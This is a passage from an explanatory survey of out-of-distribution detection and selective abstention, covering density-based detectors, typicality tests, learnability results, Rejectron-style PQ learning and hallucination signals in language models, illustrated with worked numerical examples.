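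A different view is that the density estimates are bad. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many density models fit the same training data and that ordinary training picks just one. Averaging several models should then help, but Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five separately trained Glow networks and found almost the same gap. Five networks of the same design may share errors, so this result doesn't rule out bad estimates as the cause. If bad estimates were the whole problem, an exact density would solve it.

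### An exact density can give the wrong verdict

Suppose familiar readings from an instrument follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector uses this exact density. Outside readings are also normally distributed with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 0.1. The familiar density peaks at zero with a value of 0.40, so the detector rates zero as the most familiar reading. But the outside density at zero is 3.99, ten times as high.

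Bayes' rule shows what the detector should have computed. Let q(x) be the outside density and π the share of inputs that come from outside. The probability that a given input comes from outside is

P(outside | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(x) leaves only π and the ratio q(x) / p(x). If half of the readings come from outside, a reading of zero has a 91 percent probability of being one of them. Even a detector that knows the familiar density p(x) exactly can't determine the ratio from it alone.

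A threshold on p(x) that accepts 95 percent of familiar readings flags only those below −1.96 or above 1.96. Outside readings practically never fall that far from zero, so FPR95 is 100 percent, and the AUROC is 6 percent. If the outside readings instead have a standard deviation of 10, their density at zero is 0.04, and a reading of zero has a 9 percent probability of coming from outside. The same detector now has an AUROC of 94 percent, although the familiar data has not changed.

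A detector that flags low densities therefore makes an implicit assumption about the outside distribution. Its rule matches the ratio when q(x) is constant, meaning that outside inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that Bishop's method has this interpretation. They also cite a concurrent proof that no test can beat chance when the outside distribution is unspecified.

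### The same inputs in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh have another argument against relying on density, which does not mention outside data at all. Density depends on the units or coordinates in which somebody records the inputs. If f is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates in one dimension, the density at the new point f(x) is

p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f stretches the scale, probability spreads out and the density falls. Where f compresses the scale, the density rises.

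Suppose the times between customer arrivals at a shop average one minute and follow an exponential distribution, with density exp(−x) at x minutes. One engineer records the minutes and another records their natural logarithm. Taking the logarithm multiplies the density by x.

| Interval | Density in minutes | Density in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 minute | 0.37 | 0.37 |
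| 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Each engineer sets a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar intervals. The first detector flags everything over 3 minutes, while the second flags intervals under about 2.5 seconds and over about 4.8 minutes. The detectors disagree about a one-second interval and a four-minute one, even though both engineers know the exact density and have the same information. A third engineer could record each interval's percentile, which makes the density 1 everywhere, so no interval is less probable than any other.

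Le Lan and Dinh proved that for practically any ranking of inputs, there are coordinates in which ordering the inputs by density gives that ranking. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

Density can also fail on ordinary pixel values, without any contrived rescaling. Those values already reflect choices that people made for other reasons, such as how a manufacturer tuned a camera's sensor. Le Lan and Dinh constructed an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black, a few are white, and even fewer are a very dark gray. A person would pick out the white pixels. However, the white pixels all lie within a tiny range of colors, so their density equals that of the black ones, and a density detector flags only the dark gray.

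A better objection is that changing coordinates cannot matter where the density of the familiar data is zero, because it stays zero. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect density would identify them in any coordinates. The concurrent study makes this argument and attributes the reversal to errors in the trained networks. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest random noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. This reply is not fully convincing, because the density at a house number would still be extremely small in pixel coordinates. The failure on SVHN may well come largely from estimation errors. The coordinate argument shows only that removing those errors would not guarantee detection in general.

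### Choosing what to compare with

The ratio q(x) / p(x) doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same amount. Several detectors therefore compare two likelihoods, the second of which researchers have to supply. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, some train a second model on corrupted copies of the training images, and others use a compression program. Both methods are meant to cancel out the advantage of simple images.

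These corrections can help a lot. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, a likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 8 to 81 percent for SVHN against CIFAR-10, and from 27 to 99 percent for MNIST against FashionMNIST. But choosing a comparison means guessing what outside inputs look like. For example, a ratio that corrects for simplicity has no obvious advantage when an outside image is as complex as the familiar ones.

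*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still uses likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs, but disturbs each input first. The method stores a bank of familiar examples and disturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. The correction still works when the flow model receives only noise instead of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored examples, as in a distance score.

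### Too likely to be typical

Another reply keeps the familiar density but changes how the detector uses it. In many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike anything the distribution produces. For example, if a vector has 3,072 independent normal entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest when every entry is zero. But the vector's length is almost always close to 55, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies in a thin shell far from the peak.

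Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical. The score is

S(x) = |log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average log-likelihood of familiar examples held back from training. A likelihood can now be suspicious because it is too high. House numbers that average 2.39 bits per dimension stand out against familiar images that average 3.46. The test caught the outside data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

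Typicality tests work best on groups of inputs. In the instrument example, log p(x) depends only on x², and a single reading near zero is not unusual. But the mean of x² over 100 familiar readings is about 1, give or take 0.14, while over 100 outside readings with standard deviation 0.1 it is about 0.01. The test easily detects the new source if the 100 readings arrive together from one source, but it can't identify which readings in a mixed stream to decline.

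The test's result also depends on which property of the input it checks. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the same high-dimensional normal distribution. A vector of zeros has a very atypical length, but the average of its entries is 0, which is typical. A vector of ones has the typical length of 55, but its average is 1, while familiar averages stay within a few hundredths of zero. Nothing in the familiar data determines which property matters. Changing coordinates can also make the test useless, because if every input has a density of 1, as with percentiles, every likelihood is typical.

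More recent tests check many properties at once. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a generative model that can compute exact probabilities for parts of an input as well as the whole. They average these probabilities over a batch and compare the averages with the values the model predicts for familiar data. The method beat a typicality test on tabular data and handwritten digits, but they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish two sources that agree on all the chosen averages.

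### Better generative models that detect worse

Improving a model of the familiar density need not improve detection if detection depends on a different quantity. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar data have mean 0, outside data have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A generative model with the correct mean of 0 ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of 86 percent. Moving the model's mean far into the negative numbers makes it describe the data very badly, but it then ranks smaller numbers as more familiar. The ratio of the familiar density to the outside density gives the same ranking, and the AUROC rises to 92 percent.

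They found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They started with the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, which fits a normal distribution to each class, and gradually replaced its measured covariance with one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. As they did this, the model fit familiar images steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

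A worse fit can also make detection worse. When Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10, detection improved with the fit up to a point and then declined. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained generative models mostly detect better than fully trained ones. Stopping early does not always solve the problem, however, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout Glow's training.

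A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist images as out-of-distribution but failed badly on Textures. Li and colleagues scored each image by how well the model could remove noise they had added to it. The model often accurately restored textures it had never trained on, so accurate restoration did not indicate that an image resembled the training data.

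Even an accurate density can describe the data at the wrong level of detail. In another of their examples, the familiar images are half dogs and half cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A generative model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. That rating is correct but useless for detecting horses. Modeling only "dog" and "cat" would be better, but the engineer has to know in advance which differences to ignore.

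### What an algorithm can learn without seeing the outside

The examples so far show particular methods failing, but learning theory addresses whether any method could succeed. The setup is a list of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar distribution and an outside distribution. An algorithm must produce a detector from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable on such a list if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance in every situation, given enough examples. They measure performance by both error rate and AUROC.

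In the instrument example, suppose the list contains two situations, one where outside readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and one where it is 10, and half of all readings come from outside. The best detector for the first situation flags readings between −0.22 and 0.22, and the best for the second flags readings beyond −2.16 and 2.16. Each has an error rate of about 10 percent in its own situation. The familiar examples are the same in both, so an algorithm cannot determine from them which detector to produce. If it produces the first detector and the second situation holds, the error rate is 58 percent.

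Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable when the list includes every situation, because familiar and outside data may overlap. Even without overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, an algorithm could in principle wait until it has seen nearly every familiar input and flag the rest. Digital images meet this condition, but a small color image has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible versions, so the result offers little practical help. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

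In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a fixed number of examples to be enough for a given error rate in every situation on the list. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach that error rate, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the situation.

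Suppose we know that outside readings always lie more than 1 unit from the range of familiar readings. The algorithm can then safely accept everything within 1 unit of a training example and flag the rest. With examples at 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0, it accepts readings from 1.0 to 3.7 and from 4.0 to 6.0. It may raise a false alarm at 3.8, but it never accepts an outside reading. More familiar examples fill the gaps, and the algorithm can use new ones to check its rate of false alarms. If the familiar range is at most 10 units wide, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance. If the range has no width limit, the algorithm has to keep collecting examples until false alarms are rare.

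Their no-free-lunch theorem shows why the number cannot be fixed in the unlimited case. Readings at 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are far enough apart that any combination of them could be familiar and the rest outside. Uniform learning is impossible if a list allows every such division for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, and every distribution of probability within the resulting regions. Non-uniform learning may still succeed, as it does here.

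The following table shows what the results of Garov and Chaudhuri require. Every row assumes that familiar and outside data do not overlap.

| Further assumption | What this means for outside inputs | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | They can lie arbitrarily close to familiar inputs | No | No |
| A known minimum distance | They are never close to familiar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
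| Familiar or outside density changes gradually | They cannot crowd right up against many familiar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| Convex familiar region, with a density | They never lie between two familiar inputs | Yes | No |

The negative result in the first row disproves a conjecture from earlier work by Fang's group. However many familiar examples an algorithm has, they could have come from infinitely many situations in which familiar and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. In some of these situations, out-of-distribution inputs fall in the gaps between the examples.

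The minimum-distance assumption is the closest to what nearest-neighbor detectors rely on. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that it may hold for the features of a suitably trained network, but it did not hold for the three-class network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely. Evidence of how close outside inputs come has to come from those inputs, which may be available unlabeled once the system is in use.

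## Can abstention be guaranteed for inputs of any kind?

A threshold calibrated on old data limits errors only while new inputs come from the same source, and a detector needs assumptions about what outside inputs look like. Some learning theorists have tried to avoid both assumptions by assuming instead that the right answers follow a rule from a known collection. If they do, a system can sometimes work out that an answer must be right, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. This is the strongest theoretical case that abstention can answer Smith's objection.

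### Always right or silent

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted programs that could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces is never wrong when it answers yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" would qualify, so they also required that, with high probability, the program give that answer for only a small share of inputs from the training distribution.

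Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples. Given a new input, the program works out the answer under each remaining candidate, and it declines unless they all agree. The true rule is one of the candidates and always fits the examples, so the method never removes it, and a unanimous answer has to be right wherever the input came from. One example is the tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The candidates might disagree about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died, and the program could then decline instead of guessing.

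However, such a program may hardly ever answer. Suppose the true rule is that readings within some interval are positive, and all the training examples are negative. Any reading that has not yet appeared could lie inside a tiny positive interval, so at least one candidate rule classifies it as positive and the program must decline to answer. The same can happen with rectangles. Kivinen showed in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (1992) that no finite number of examples is enough to learn them reliably and usefully.

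Kivinen also studied rules that require every attribute on some list to be present, and showed that the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes. Suppose inputs have 100 yes-or-no attributes, each present in half of the inputs, and the program has seen no positive examples. An input with 50 attributes present might be positive, because the correct rule might require exactly those 50. The program can exclude that rule only if it has seen a negative example with all 50, and only about one random example in 10¹⁵ has them. Adding two more attributes makes such examples about half as common.

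Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, developed a similar requirement for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and its actions affect which examples it sees next. The learner receives inputs one at a time and must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". The learner faces similar limits, since it cannot learn even intervals. According to *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), the standard version also covers only learners that can represent their environment exactly.

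### Few errors on one source, few rejections on another

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained much better results by allowing a few errors and giving the learner more information. The learner receives labeled examples from a training distribution P and unlabeled examples from a test distribution Q, which can be anything at all. It produces a selective classifier that must satisfy

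P(answered wrongly, for an input from Q) + P(rejected, for an input from P) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. They call this PQ learning.

The requirement counts rejections on P, although the classifier will be used on Q, because no useful limit on rejections from Q can hold for every Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, rejecting every input from Q may be right. Counting rejections on P still prevents the learner from meeting the requirement by rejecting every input.

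The unlabeled examples matter because almost any learned classifier makes a mistake somewhere. A spammer who finds one explicit image that a filter accepts can send thousands of copies. Each copy looks as ordinary as the original, so a filter whose rejection rule was fixed before the copies arrived will accept them all. Only the number of near-identical images is suspicious, and the filter can account for it if its rule is set after the unlabeled images arrive.

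For example, suppose the positive readings form an interval, and the training readings are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, of which only 4, 5 and 6 are positive. The true interval begins somewhere between 2 and 4 and ends somewhere between 6 and 8. A learner that abstains on new readings in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors.

If all seven readings are negative, the true interval must fit in a gap between two of them, below 1, or above 9. A learner that must never be wrong would have to decline every new reading. But if it may make a few errors, it can decline only the readings in gaps where many unlabeled readings fall. It can then be wrong only in a gap that contains few readings.

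### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

The algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations*, called Rejectron, extends this idea to other collections of rules.

1. It trains a classifier h on the labeled examples. Since the true rule is in the collection, h can fit all of them.
2. It searches the collection for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the unlabeled test examples as possible, counting only those it has not yet rejected.
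3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test examples, it rejects all inputs on which the two rules differ, including future ones, and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops. The final selective classifier gives h's answer to every input that it has not rejected.

For the seven negative readings, let ε be 10 percent and let h be the rule that labels every reading negative. Of 20 unlabeled readings, nine lie between 6 and 8, five lie above 9, and each of the six other gaps contains one. The first rival labels everything between 6 and 8 positive. It differs from h on 45 percent of the readings, so Rejectron rejects that gap. The second rival labels the readings above 9 positive and differs from h on 25 percent, so Rejectron rejects those too. Any further rival can differ from h on only one reading, or 5 percent, so the algorithm stops and labels the remaining six readings negative.

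Errors are limited because the true rule is also a possible rival. It agrees with h on all the training examples, so if it disagreed with h on more than ε of the test examples that remain, Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few examples from P. No rival disagrees with h on a training example, so the rejection rule accepts all the training examples. Each round adds one rival and rejects more than ε of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rivals. A rule that is built from so few rivals and accepts all the training examples will probably accept most new examples from P.

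Engineers can find a rival by training a new classifier on a mixture of the remaining test examples, labeled with the opposite of h's answers, and many copies of the training examples, labeled with h's own answers. However, the proof assumes that training always finds the rule with the fewest errors. Ordinary neural-network training doesn't ensure this, and if it misses a rival, errors may remain.

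PQ learning measures errors as a share of all test inputs, whereas selective risk is their share of the answered inputs. In the example, at most one of the 20 readings, or 5 percent, gets a wrong answer. But Rejectron answered only six readings, so the selective risk could be as high as 17 percent.

### What the guarantee costs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with n labeled and n unlabeled examples, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, where

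ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the collection of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two readings in all four ways but can't label three readings positive, negative, positive.

The following figures come from putting δ = 0.01 into the formula:

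| VC dimension d | Examples of each kind, n | Limit on rejections from P | Limit on errors on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 34% | 68% |

These are worst-case limits, and actual performance may be much better. For a network with millions of weights, d is typically at least in the millions, and ε* exceeds 100 percent for any dataset of ordinary size, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

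A better algorithm couldn't improve the rate much. For some collections of rules, no learner can get the sum of errors and rejections below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabeled examples. When training and test inputs come from the same source, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many labeled examples. In PQ learning, reducing the sum of errors and rejections to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many.

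The theorem also leads to a limit on rejections from the new source:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the classifier rejects 1 percent of inputs from P and the distance is 0.2, it rejects at most 21 percent of inputs from Q. If P and Q don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the classifier may reject every input from Q. A second limit applies to inputs that are at most, for example, five times as common in Q as in P. With the same 1 percent rejection rate on P, rejected inputs of this kind make up at most 5 percent of all inputs from Q.

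A related theorem covers an adversary who can inspect the trained classifier h before choosing the test examples. Rejectron still limits the errors, because it decides what to reject only after the adversary has chosen. This is stronger than any guarantee for a calibrated threshold, but it limits only the average error. Rejectron stops when rivals disagree on no more than a share ε of the test examples, so it may answer a single strange input wrongly. The wiki entry *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) argues that the usual bounds in learning theory are too weak where one mistaken prediction could cause a catastrophe, and this objection also applies to Rejectron's guarantee.

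### A test with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on images of eight lowercase letters, training on 56,000 images. They built two test sets, each half ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. The rest of the second came from an adversary who found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, slightly changing a single pixel in each.

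The test used URejectron, a variant that doesn't need training labels. The full algorithm searches for pairs of rules that agree on the training examples but disagree on many test examples. The experiment used a version that ran only one round. It trained a network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that it confidently placed in the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and had a low error rate on both test sets.

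The comparison method was SelectiveNet, a network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain. On the set with capitals, it made errors on only 0.8 percent, and almost all the inputs it rejected were capitals. On the adversary's set, its reported error rate was 77 percent. Half of that set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never got wrong, so the figure probably describes only part of the set. Unlabeled test data were therefore essential against repeated mistakes but made little difference for a natural shift that was easy to see.

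The method also trained on images from the source it had to recognize, an advantage few detectors have. Lee and Kang's detector likewise did far better on an outside dataset when they fitted it to other images from that dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that handwriting is less realistic than explicit images or medical scans.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

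PQ learning places no restrictions on Q, but it requires unlabeled examples from Q. It also assumes that the true rule is the same for P and Q and belongs to the known collection.

Unlabeled examples are often easy to get, but they may come too late. Nobody had lunar echoes from the new radars at Thule before the first moonrise there, and a warning system has to work before such examples exist. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest applying the method to batches of inputs or in hindsight. A website could check each day's images overnight, and a hospital could still learn from a cluster of strange lung scans weeks after taking them.

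If the true rule changes while the inputs stay the same, as with the new threshold for hypertension, the unlabeled examples give Rejectron no basis for rejecting anything.

The assumption about the collection is the hardest to check. Suppose every rule in a radar's collection has the form "missile if the echo is stronger than t". In the training data, harmless echoes have strengths up to 3, and missiles have strengths from 7 to 9, so every threshold between 3 and 7 fits. The moon then rises and produces echoes of strength 12. All these thresholds label the lunar echoes as missiles, so no rival rule's label differs from h's, and Rejectron doesn't reject any of them. Adding a million unlabeled lunar echoes wouldn't change this, because the algorithm can reject only echoes with strengths between 3 and 7.

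The theorem is still valid because the true rule is not in the collection. No threshold on strength gives the right answer for both missiles and the moon. Rivest and Sloan's method would fail in the same way, because the candidates would all agree on the wrong answer. The five networks that all labeled a truck "cat" had a similar problem.

The result changes if the collection also includes rules that use an echo's frequency shift. By McManus's account, the frequency shift of the lunar echoes did not fit a missile. A rival rule could then label an echo as a missile only if it is strong and its frequency shift is in the range seen for missiles. This rule fits the training data and disagrees with h about the moon, so Rejectron rejects the lunar echoes if they make up more than ε of the test data. But somebody had to suspect that the frequency shift might matter and include rules that use it.

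URejectron does a little better with thresholds alone. Since it doesn't use the training labels, it can compare a threshold of 10 with one of 13. Both classify every training echo the same way, but they classify an echo of 12 differently, so URejectron rejects it if there are enough such echoes. It would also reject unusually strong echoes from real missiles, which Rejectron labels correctly. And if lunar echoes were about as strong as those of missiles, two thresholds that matched on a large training set would classify almost all the lunar echoes the same way.

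A larger collection is more likely to contain the true rule, but it also raises d and leads to more rejections. If the collection contains every possible rule, then for any input outside the training data, some rules that fit the training data will give different answers. Choosing the collection therefore requires some knowledge of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a case in which the collection contains only a nearly correct rule, with an error rate of at most η on both sources. They showed that no learner can then guarantee keeping both errors on Q and rejections on P below √(η/8), which is 5 percent when η is 2 percent. Rejectron comes close to this limit, but someone has to know η in advance, and measuring the error rate on Q requires labels from Q.

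Engineers might also use abstention instead of collecting better data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that identified gender from photographs of faces and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training images showed mostly light-skinned faces. They advise against PQ learning in such cases, since the system might abstain mostly on people who were underrepresented in the training data.

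### Rejecting a whole source

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, which has a simpler aim. The algorithm compares the new inputs with the training distribution and may refuse the entire source. If there is no shift, it must accept the source and classify its inputs accurately. A hospital would then decide whether to use the classifier at all, instead of deciding case by case.

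The first algorithms of this kind compare averages of the features and of their products. They run quickly, but *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reports that they may reject a source because of a shift much smaller than the error rate the user will accept. For example, one unusual patient in a thousand could make the classifier unavailable for the other 999.

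The 2024 algorithms accept a moderate shift because they only check whether certain averages have become too large. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, so its average square is 1. At a new site, 95 percent of inputs look the same, but 5 percent have a value of 10. The average square rises to about 6. Nearly all inputs with values above 5 are outliers, so the algorithm can discard all inputs above 5 without losing many ordinary ones, and the average square returns to about 1. The actual algorithms do this for a large family of polynomials of the features.

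The same technique makes PQ learning faster. Earlier algorithms relied on training procedures that can take exponential time, even for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. If the training inputs follow a normal distribution, the new algorithm learns such rules in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, for any fixed ε.

For this speed, the main results also assume that the training data has either normally distributed features or yes-or-no features in which every combination is equally likely. Real photographs and medical records fit neither description. As before, the new inputs can come from any source, and the learner needs unlabeled examples of them.

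Goel, Shetty and colleagues also obtain results when no rule in the collection is perfect. Their error limits then depend on

λ = the smallest possible sum, for a single rule, of its error rate in training and its error rate on the new source.

Suppose missiles produce half of the training echoes and the moon produces half of the new ones. A threshold below 12 gets all the lunar echoes wrong, and a threshold above 12 misses all the training missiles. Either way, λ is at least 50 percent, so a limit based on it offers no useful protection.

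### Stopping partway through a task

When a system controls a car, one wrong action can lead to situations a good driver would never have reached. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that learn by imitating an expert. The learner receives recordings of what the expert saw and did in a training environment. For the test environment, it receives only what the expert saw, such as dashcam footage with no record of the steering.

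A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The SeqRejectron algorithm finds the policies in a given collection that match all the training demonstrations. It picks one of them to drive and a small group of the others as validators. The system stops at the first situation in which any validator would act differently from the driving policy. If the true expert policy is in the collection, the system must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

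A small group of validators is enough by symmetry. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one rival at random from the same pool and run them on the same recording. The rival has at most a one in 20 chance of disagreeing with the driving policy before any validator does. Goel, Pei and Wang use game theory to extend this to every rival in the collection. The expert's own policy is one of those rivals, so the validators will usually stop the system no later than its first departure from what the expert would do.

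Checking the whole run together also takes less data. If Rejectron were applied to each step separately, the number of demonstrations required would grow with the square of the number of steps. With SeqRejectron, it need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total penalty for a run stays limited and the system uses the same policy at every step. If the expert sometimes acts at random, a single difference means little, so a modified version adds up small differences and stops when the total exceeds a limit. That version needs more data. Even in a single-step task, the number of labeled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, while 1/ε² is enough for experts that don't act at random.

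Goel, Pei and Wang tested the idea in a simulated lunar lander. They trained it without wind, then tested it with wind and a stronger initial push. They ran 20 trials, each with 30 labeled and 30 unlabeled runs. With a suitable limit on disagreement, the system rarely stopped in calm conditions and often stopped in the wind. However, they replaced the validator selection in the proof with a faster heuristic, so the experiment doesn't directly test the guarantee.

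The method partly relaxes the assumption that the collection contains the true rule. Let Δ be the probability that the best policy in the collection departs from the expert at some point during a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. With enough data, the stopping rate and the extra cost grow roughly in proportion to √Δ. The two environments may have different experts, as long as one policy in the collection closely imitates both.

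The data requirement, however, is stronger than in ordinary PQ learning, because a competent expert must already be operating in the new environment. We also can't tell from the test recordings whether Δ is small there, because they don't include the expert's actions, which are needed to measure how often the best policy departs from the expert.

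## Do language models know when to decline a question?

The methods described so far need someone to specify which inputs are familiar or which rules might be right. This is much harder to do for a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it can produce a fluent reply to almost any input. Researchers call a plausible but false reply a hallucination. To avoid one, the model can output "I don't know", a request for a missing detail or a note that the question rests on a mistake.

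### What counts as unfamiliar text

The training distribution is still fairly clear for a model with one narrow job. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studied a model adapted to summarize BBC news articles. Earlier researchers had found that such a model often outputs only "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. A common detector averages the feature vectors of a text's tokens and measures the Mahalanobis distance of that average. But averaging can erase what makes a text unusual. For example, a familiar text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an unfamiliar one with tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD learns which tokens to give more weight. Its average FPR95 across four outside collections, including CNN articles and Reddit posts, was 4.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for the best earlier method.

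Hofmann and colleagues tested only small models, and they list several obstacles to using such detectors with large general-purpose ones. Developers often keep the training data secret. The data are also so broad that it is hard to find text that is certainly outside them. Training has several phases, so it is unclear which data should define "familiar". A typical chatbot first learns to predict the text in a huge collection, then imitates examples of good answers, and is then rewarded for replies that people prefer or a program can verify. A question about medieval tax law may resemble a lot of text from the first phase but nothing from the later ones.

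A language model can also fail on questions that look ordinary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Questions about birthdays are common, so a detector for strange questions would be unlikely to flag this one. Most safeguards for language models therefore look for signs that the answer is wrong.

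### Agreement among answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an answer whose L tokens had probabilities q_1 to q_L, the log-perplexity is

−(log q_1 + … + log q_L) / L.

A high log-perplexity means that the model gave its own wording a low probability. This was a weak signal for the news summarizer, with an average AUROC of 64 percent and 42 percent on CNN articles, which is worse than guessing. In an English-to-French translation test, log-perplexity averaged 72 percent and was competitive with the distance scores. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A sentence has few good translations, but an article has many good summaries, so a summarizer spreads its probability over many wordings even when it is working well.

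Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates semantic entropy by applying the formula for H from the ensemble method to each group's share of the answers.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" twice. The entropy of the wordings is 1.03, but the semantic entropy is zero because the answers all mean the same thing. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 have different meanings, so their semantic entropy is log 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. A system that declines questions above a threshold of semantic entropy would probably have declined the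 birthday question.

Semantic entropy would work less well on another of Kalai's questions, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. If eight of the answers were 2, the semantic entropy would be 0.50, the same as for a question that the model gets right eight times out of ten. If all ten were 2, it would be zero, as for the capital of France. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently, for the same reason that an ensemble can't flag a truck that all its networks label "cat".

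### Confidence when evidence is missing

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether that number falls when the model has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from 15 to 18 still frames per video and then from only 6. With 15 to 18 frames, accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71 lowered the error rate from 23.6 to 9.4 percent and kept 63.7 percent of the answers.

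The model's median stated confidence was still 0.9 with two thirds of the frames gone, and the mean fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz also found that the probability the model gave to its chosen option rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. He concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know".

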